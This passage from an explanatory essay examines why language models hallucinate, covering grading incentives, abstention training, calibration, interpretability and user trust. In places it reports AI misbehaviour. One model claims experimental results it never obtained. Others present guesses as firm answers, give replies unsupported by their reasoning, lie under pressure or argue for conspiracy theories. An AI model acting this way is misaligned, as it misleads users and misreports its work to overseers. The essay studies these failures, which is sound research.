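Here $s$ is the singleton rate and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 per cent. With one million statements, it is about 8 per cent because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

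The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose 100 statements include 20 people mentioned once each and ten celebrities mentioned eight times each. Two thirds of the people appear once, but the singleton rate is 20 per cent. The errors fall on people who don't appear at all, and the singletons only indicate how many of those people there are. A model could make these errors even if it had memorized everyone who appears once.

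This is also only a lower bound. A country's capital appears many times in any large body of text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the theorem forces no errors, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks are worse at storing titles than a database would be.

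The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" have a similar explanation. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. No pattern was missing from the data, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, counted correctly by spelling the word out one letter at a time.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training doesn't have to preserve the base model's imitation of human writing, so it could teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. This has only partly happened, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored.

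Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or no answer. If a model has a probability $c$ of being right, answering earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore better for any $c$ above zero, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday at random. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

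They propose taking points away for wrong answers, as some school examinations do, and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the expected score for answering is:

$$c - (1-c)\lambda$$

This is greater than zero only when $c > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To set the break-even point at a chosen threshold $t$, let $\lambda = t/(1-t)$, and answering then pays only when $c > t$. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

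Take a model that is 30 per cent confident in its best answer. With no penalty, answering earns 0.3 points on average, so it should guess. With a penalty of 1 the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and with a penalty of 3 it is 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. In both cases it should abstain. More confident answers survive higher penalties:

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 ($t$ = 0.75) |
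|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The blog post by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave it 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. It ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earns one point, the ranking reverses once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

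In the same example, OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its lower accuracy, so the incentive isn't overwhelming. Leaderboards affect training only indirectly, by influencing which data, methods and versions developers keep, and a developer that cares enough about errors can ignore leaderboards.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether ordinary scoring discourages a method that reduces errors. In the 2026 version of their paper, they had four leading models from late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors for all four but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved.

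### Preferences and unfamiliar facts

Preference training, like tests with fixed answers, pushes models to guess, because a rater who can't check a person's birthday may well prefer a response that gives a date. If so, training on those choices would teach a model to sound sure whether or not it is right.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. WildBench, the one test of the ten that might give some credit for abstaining, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. An honest "I don't know" could easily score 3 or 4. But this rubric guides a language model's grading and doesn't measure what human raters prefer.

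In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models on 500 multiple-choice questions. The models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 9 percentage points more after training on preferences than after the preceding stage, in which they learned to imitate example responses. This would be expected if raters favored assured answers, but Moon did not vary the preferences, so something else in the training may be responsible. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which preference training reduced hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters can recognize much more easily than a wrong birthday.

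A model can also learn to guess from correct answers. If developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) with correct answers to questions it could not previously answer, it may learn both the facts and a general habit of answering questions when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which hallucinations first fell and then rose as fine-tuning on new information continued.

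Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *TruthRL*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on questions with correct answers, and tested it on four sets of questions without supplying any documents. Wrong answers rose from 53 to 75 per cent of all responses, correct ones fell from 32 to 25 per cent, and the model almost entirely stopped abstaining. When they supplied relevant documents, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38 to 41 per cent, but wrong answers still rose from 54 to 59 per cent.

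Not all fine-tuning does this much damage. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning left the error rates of several small models about the same or slightly higher. Extra training on the questions where a model's own probabilities were low made no difference. Training the model to abstain on those questions reduced errors, turning about seven wrong answers into abstentions for every correct answer lost. This suggests that the response a model is trained to give matters more than the amount of training.

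### Does mathematics make hallucination inevitable?

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that no improvement in training or design can produce a model that never hallucinates. One of their proofs uses Cantor's diagonalization method. They list all possible models as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. They then define the "true" answer to each input $s_i$ as something other than what model $h_i$ returns for it, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one input.

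Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a language model were wrong in only finitely many cases, a program could look up the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

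Both arguments show that a model can't be right about everything, but not how often it will be wrong when people use it. In the diagonal argument, Mohsin and colleagues construct an artificial truth that disagrees with each model somewhere, and a single failure among infinitely many inputs is enough for the proof. Even infinitely many failures can be a negligible share of inputs. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but hardly any whole numbers are powers of ten.

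The proofs also don't let a model usefully abstain. In the halting argument, the model may return only "halts" or "doesn't halt". In the diagonal argument, a model that replied "I don't know" would count as hallucinating because its reply differed from the constructed answer. Mohsin and colleagues recognize that a model could refuse to answer, but treat this as a form of incompleteness. That's fair if the goal is a model that answers every question. But a user worried about confident falsehoods would be happy with a model that sometimes declined to answer. This is why Kalai and colleagues can accept that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent and still deny that hallucination is inevitable.

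### Errors on facts the model has

The birthday theorem concerns facts missing from the training text. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how far missing facts explain the errors of actual models. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a detail that rules one out, and the model must pick the other without web search. They also asked separately about the facts behind that detail, to check whether the model could supply them.

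Error rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37 per cent for a version of DeepSeek V3.2 that answers without reasoning first. In six of the eight model settings, more than half the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. The model got both wrong in at most 5.5 per cent of the errors. When Hu and colleagues put the scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors.

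Missing knowledge still made errors much more likely. GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting chose the wrong scientist 8 per cent of the time when it had both facts, and 35 per cent of the time when it lacked at least one. But most of its errors came from questions where it had both facts, because there were far more of those questions.

Hu and colleagues propose that a frequent association in the training text can override the detail that should settle the question. One of their example questions is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In a separate set of 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6 to 36 per cent.

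Hu and colleagues have weaker evidence for the cause of the errors than for the errors themselves. They could not inspect the models' training text, so they never measured how often the associations appeared in it. The simplest version of the idea, that models favor the more famous scientist, was wrong, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong choice was the more famous of the two. The researchers speculate that links between particular people and particular awards or institutions matter more than fame.

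These results don't contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum and allows for other causes, but they limit what penalties could achieve. A penalty helps when a model has low confidence in an answer and could abstain, but many of these errors seem to be confident. Hu and colleagues tried to detect them in Llama 3.1 8B with three standard measures of uncertainty, which scored between 0.53 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the models had to choose between two names on every question, the study can't show whether they would have abstained if allowed to.

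### Training that rewards abstention

If the incentive account is right, changing the reward while keeping everything else the same should change how much a model guesses. Researchers can test this directly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of ability and a bad incentive as causes but don't separate them by experiment. TruthRL comes close to separating them.

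Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other version differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

The difference matters most for questions the model can't answer. Suppose one of its responses is wrong and another is "I don't know". Under the two-way reward both get −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward the abstention scores higher than the wrong answer, so training makes abstaining more likely. If one of the responses is correct, it scores higher than the abstention, and training moves the model towards answering.

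These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with documents supplied, averaged over the four sets of questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers produced the most accurate model but almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that approach, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by about 8 points and wrong answers by 29 points. That is a good trade for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The model trained with the three-way reward was also still more accurate than before training. Without documents, the three-way reward left accuracy roughly unchanged at 31 per cent and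 cut wrong answers from 53 to 21 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. By the same arithmetic, a reward of −0.5 makes answering worthwhile above 25 per cent confidence, a reward of 0 above 50 per cent, and a reward of 0.5 above 75 per cent. On the question set they had trained on, the model abstained 15, 24 and 34 per cent of the time respectively, and its wrong answers fell from 27 to 19 to 16 per cent. This is good evidence that incentives during training affect how much a model guesses, at least in small models answering short questions.

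Teaching abstention by example worked less well. Wei and colleagues compared their three-way reward with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it failed in repeated attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, the original model solved 83 per cent. The R-Tuning model solved 2 per cent and abstained on 91 per cent, while the model trained with the three-way reward solved 85 per cent and abstained on 3 per cent.

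Rewards can also produce too much abstention. If every response to a question is "I don't know", all the responses get the same score, which gives no signal for changing the model. A model that abstains this way on most questions may keep doing so. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with this kind of collapse, which did not happen in TruthRL.

### Objections to changing the scores

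Stating a penalty in the question works only if models respond to it, and small models mostly don't. Moon gave 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters questions that stated a confidence threshold. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but they fell by 0.8 points, which suggests that the models responded to the wording and that the threshold itself had almost no effect.

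To test whether the models just had poor estimates of their own accuracy, Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, along with the threshold. The model only had to compare the two. The models scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models do better, and all four in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. They still guessed too much, and at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored higher by never answering. These failures suggest that stating a penalty does not yet work well as an instruction, but they are weaker evidence against using stated penalties in tests, because a test that only marks answers right or wrong would not have revealed the problem. It is less clear whether developers could fix the problem by training models for such tests. Moon trained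 one small model to follow stated thresholds, and it did not respond consistently to thresholds it had not been trained on.

Another difficulty is that users rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions, so a model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. They reply that the harm from a wrong answer depends on the situation, and that developers would struggle to agree on a hidden penalty, whereas a stated one is at least fair to every model. This is a good defense of the test, but it doesn't show that a model would stay cautious when a user simply asks for a birthday.

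Penalties could also make models less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions. But abstaining can also reduce hallucinations. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave an acceptable description 39 per cent of the time, but Llama, which abstained more, hallucinated on 30 per cent of questions and Gemma on 59 per cent. A stated threshold discourages excessive caution, because a model loses points if it abstains when its confidence is above the threshold. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and one suited to medical questions would be far too strict for a pub quiz.

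Better scoring also depends on correct answer keys. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that some widely used tests contain flawed questions, and that a model that rightly abstains on one still loses out under any scoring rule. It also observes that methods such as TruthRL will remain isolated as long as the tests that rank models grade answers only as right or wrong. AA-Omniscience is an exception because its net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

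Finally, a score with three categories gives no credit for a useful hedge. "Probably in autumn, but I don't know the date" would have given the volunteer collecting birthdays true information about Kalai's birthday, but a grader would have to mark it as an abstention or a failed answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that three categories are still better than two.

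## What a model registers about its own uncertainty and what it says

A hedge such as "probably in autumn" is useful only if a model includes it when guessing and omits it otherwise. That requires some internal difference between a guess and a well-founded answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that such a difference can exist even though the replies didn't express any uncertainty.

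### Three ways to read confidence

The most direct measure is the probability a model gave to the words of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of two small models that handle both images and text, takes the average over the answer's tokens:

$$c_{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the answer tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The measure takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

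The result depends heavily on which tokens count as the answer. Suppose a model writes "Kalai was born on 15 June", with each word as one token. It gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the first four words, 0.1 to "15" and 0.2 to "June". The average over all six tokens is 0.71, which looks fairly confident, but the average over the date alone is 0.15. The model had only a 2 per cent chance of producing that date after the first four words.

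Another way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. For Kalai's birthday, that was one time in three. This method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

The last method is to have the model state its confidence, as a number or in words such as "probably". This is the only one of the three that users see in the answer. But the model generates this statement like any other text, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that models imitate how people express confidence in the training text instead of reporting their own uncertainty. Some small models can barely state their confidence at all. In a five-question pilot, SmolVLM, one of the two vision models, gave a readable confidence figure only once, even with the best of three prompts.

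### Calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Take ten answers, half with a stated confidence of 90 per cent and half with 60 per cent:

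| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25.

A model could get this down to zero by stating 50 per cent for all ten answers, since five of them are correct, but that would not help someone decide which answers to check. So researchers also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers make 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them, and 12 are ties, so the score is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6. Stating 50 per cent every time would score 0.5, the same as chance.

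In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared the methods on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, confidence expressed in words, and confidence stated as a number. Multiple-choice questions suit token probabilities because the answer can be a single letter, which avoids the problem of which tokens to count. The models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages tested.

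Post-training seems to narrow the difference between internal measures of confidence and stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved the calibration of their stated confidence but worsened the calibration of their internal measures, although the internal measures became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may be why studies disagree about which is better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences could be better calibrated than their probabilities.

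Much of the error in models' stated confidence comes from using the wrong scale. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for a separately calibrated measure. The researchers then used another set of questions to measure how accurate the models were at each stated confidence level, and corrected the figures to match. In the ten-answer example, this would mean reading "90 per cent" as 60 and "60 per cent" as 40. This correction reduced the calibration error to between 0.005 and 0.032.

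This correction leaves discrimination in the example at 0.6, so a low error afterwards doesn't show that the figures help to pick out wrong answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports earlier tests of seven leading models in which stated confidence was too uninformative to count as valid for any of them. The figures may still be related to what a model does next. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, cites work by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later withhold its answer than of whether the answer was right.

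### Signs of guessing inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces part of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question. A default pathway leads to "can't answer", but internal features suppress it when a name is familiar. This suppression lets the model answer "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The default stays active for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers invented, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

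This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. Kalai has written many papers, so a model might well have seen his name often enough to suppress "can't answer" without having learned his birthday. Nobody has traced this in DeepSeek-V3, but it would produce the behavior that Kalai and colleagues saw.

Many current models write out their reasoning before replying, and this text sometimes shows that they are guessing. Anthropic reviewed such reasoning for Claude Opus 5, using summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest concerning pattern was a confident final answer that the reasoning didn't support. In one case, a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that the typical answer to this kind of problem was B and, without a clearer picture, chose B. Its reply explained that only one option kept the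 diagonals consistent at the shared edges, but that analysis appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

Most of these cases involved mathematics. Less often, the reply gave a different answer from the one reached in the reasoning, as when Opus 5 repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 and then gave 0.82.

Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened in training, where models also have an incentive to guess. It monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, along with some test runs, and found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses gave a seriously misleading account of how the model had reached its answer. That figure includes only cases that the automatic monitoring caught and that were at least as severe as Anthropic's published example, in which the model knowingly presented a calculation that didn't lead to its answer. A guess about a birthday that the model didn't say was a guess would probably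 not count. Staff and outside testers did complain about overconfident claims that the model later retracted.

### Translating activations into words

Written reasoning can leave things out, so researchers also look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that turns these numbers into text. The tool has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a short description of the activation at one token, and the reconstructor predicts the original numbers from that description alone.

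If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimizes the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to reconstruct, so training favors informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstructions on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

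The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the tool described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The poem changed as intended about half the time.

Anthropic used this tool on Opus 5 and listed "fabrication awareness" among the recurring themes. When the model invented facts, its activations represented them as fabricated. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example from an early version of that model. Asked to improve the computer opponent in a browser game, it wrote two strategies and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, though it could not run code. The tool's descriptions at those words included "never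 actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

This is good evidence that a model's activations can carry information that contradicts a falsehood it states, but much weaker evidence that this happens when a model gives a wrong birthday. In the game example, the conversation showed that the model had not run anything, whereas a model that guesses a date may have no information that contradicts the guess.

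It also doesn't show an intention to deceive. In another of the tool's case studies, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the calculator had returned it. The descriptions referred to deception only at the moment the model gave the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead.

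Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the claims that the version for Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were correct, but only 24 per cent of its claims about specific details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

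*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a more serious reason to doubt the verbalizer's descriptions. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns from summaries written by Claude. The researchers trained one version, for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, on deliberately false summaries. It rebuilt the activations almost as well as the normal version, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee true descriptions. The result may not carry over to Anthropic's verbalizer, because the model was small, there was little training data, and even the normal version was much less accurate than Anthropic's. Still, the verbalizer is a language model, and it could be inferring some of its remarks about fabrication from the context instead of reading them from what the original model represented.

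Anthropic also ran the tool mainly on transcripts its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and on an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one it released. Fabrication awareness evidently occurs, but Anthropic gives no overall rate, so the results don't show what share of invented facts it accompanies.

### Contradicting a stated belief

Ren and colleagues' MASK tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, without needing to look inside the model. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has more than 1,500 examples of six types. Some pressure the model to misstate well-known facts or facts supplied privately in the prompt. Others ask it to defend an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation.

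Ren and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2025, found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. Some models have since scored high. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models in the comparison.

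Mythos 5.1 did worse than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this to the model's greater willingness to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a developer requests them in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but treated the request as "low-harm". That might be reasonable for a short story, but a user who can't see the developer's instructions can't tell that the model would have answered a plain question differently.

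Other models have much lower scores, though Anthropic's measure may be more generous because it counts any response that doesn't contradict the model's belief. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured 53.6 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. The researchers then pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the score rose to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending on the method. This didn't teach the model any new facts, so many of the original failures can't have come from a lack of knowledge. The improvement was smaller for invented statistics.

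A model can guess often and still score high on MASK, because MASK doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model has no stable belief. Opus 5 scored near the top even though it sometimes presented guesses as firm answers.

### Getting the signal into the wording

If models have usable information about their own accuracy, something prevents it from reaching the text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls this a "readout failure". The best evidence for it is in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), which found one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether its answer is right and another that controls how much confidence it states. The similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would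 be about as similar. Changing the activations along the accuracy direction therefore has little direct effect on the confidence the model states.

Miao and Ungar used this to build a correction that reads the accuracy estimate from the activations, then shifts them along the confidence direction until the model's stated confidence matches the estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, which would reduce the 0.25 in the ten-answer example to roughly 0.04 to 0.06. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers could use it but chatbot users could not.

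Training can produce a similar effect without intervention at each answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to state better-calibrated confidence. After training, the model stated low confidence in wrong answers for which its internal confidence was low, where it had previously stated high confidence. Answer quality stayed the same or improved slightly. The training mostly changed how the later layers turn internal information into a stated figure, as one would expect if the original problem was in that step.

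*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an earlier method, LACIE, which trains a model with a simulated listener that accepts or rejects its answers. The method addresses both explicit phrases like "I'm not sure" and indirect signals of confidence, such as abundant detail or a claim to expertise. This approach is closer to the problem users face, because most answers contain no confidence figure, and a birthday in a well-written paragraph can sound certain without one.

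*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state its confidence based on how often its own sampled answers agreed. The preregistered test gave a negative result, and the method showed promise only in the researchers' follow-up work.

### Errors without detectable doubt

Better wording can convey only the uncertainty that the model registers. If a model has learned a wrong birthday from the web, it may give that date a high probability, repeat it in every sample and state high confidence in it. All three measures would then wrongly indicate that the date is reliable. This may be why Hu and colleagues could barely detect errors about similar scientists.

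Tran found that a measure of a model's internal confidence can rise even when its answer stays wrong. The measure was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate whether its answer is correct. Tran trained it on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to short factual questions, then asked the model to answer each question again. Of the wrong answers, 81 stayed wrong, covering 80 different questions. The probe's estimate rose on 79 of those 80 questions. The estimate seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer rather than whether the answer was true.

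Other measures moved differently in the same conversations. Stated confidence fell, the probability of the answer's tokens often rose, and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true barely changed. So a model may not have a single level of confidence that its words either match or don't. However, the probe result held up on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, and not for the other four models.

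Even those 81 errors involved some uncertainty. When Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it did so on 94 per cent of those questions, but also on 62 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

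## What makes a false answer believable

A chatbot user who asks for Kalai's birthday sees only the text of the answer, not the model's token probabilities or activations. Most people are poor at telling from the text whether an answer is right.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions. The researchers used token probabilities to measure each model's confidence in its answer, then had the model write an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence.

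The table gives discrimination scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers given one right answer and one wrong one would rate the right one higher only about 60 per cent of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged answers about it no better than anyone else.

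Readers also overestimated how accurate the models were, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. This doesn't affect the discrimination scores, because a reader who overrates every answer equally can still rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

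### Length, detail and citations

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Replies with no explanation had about nine words, giving only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People had the least confidence in replies with no explanation and the most in replies with long ones.

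The long explanations didn't help readers judge the answers. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. Readers seem to have taken the length of an explanation as a sign of quality and learned almost nothing from its content. This makes some sense for exam questions outside their field, where they had no way to check the reasoning.

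Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may be partly responsible for overconfident explanations. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed responses, so a model trained on their choices would learn to write explanations that convince readers whether or not the answer is right.

Detail can also make a false answer more believable. A reply that gave Kalai's birthplace and school along with a birthday would probably look better researched than one that gave only the date, but every added claim makes an error more likely.

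The best evidence on detail from recent models comes from research on persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it, and came away with more trust in AI.

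When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the conspiracy arguments became much less effective. This suggests that much of their persuasive effect came from false details, since a model limited to true ones can offer little support for a false theory. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot can also use false details without being told to lie, because one that needs a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones and has to add weaker ones.

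These models' arguments were meant to persuade, unlike a model's guess at a birthday. Some other results were more encouraging. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, later corrections undid the effect of the conspiracy arguments, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make such arguments.

Citations can make an answer more credible even if nobody opens them. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Everyone could search the web.

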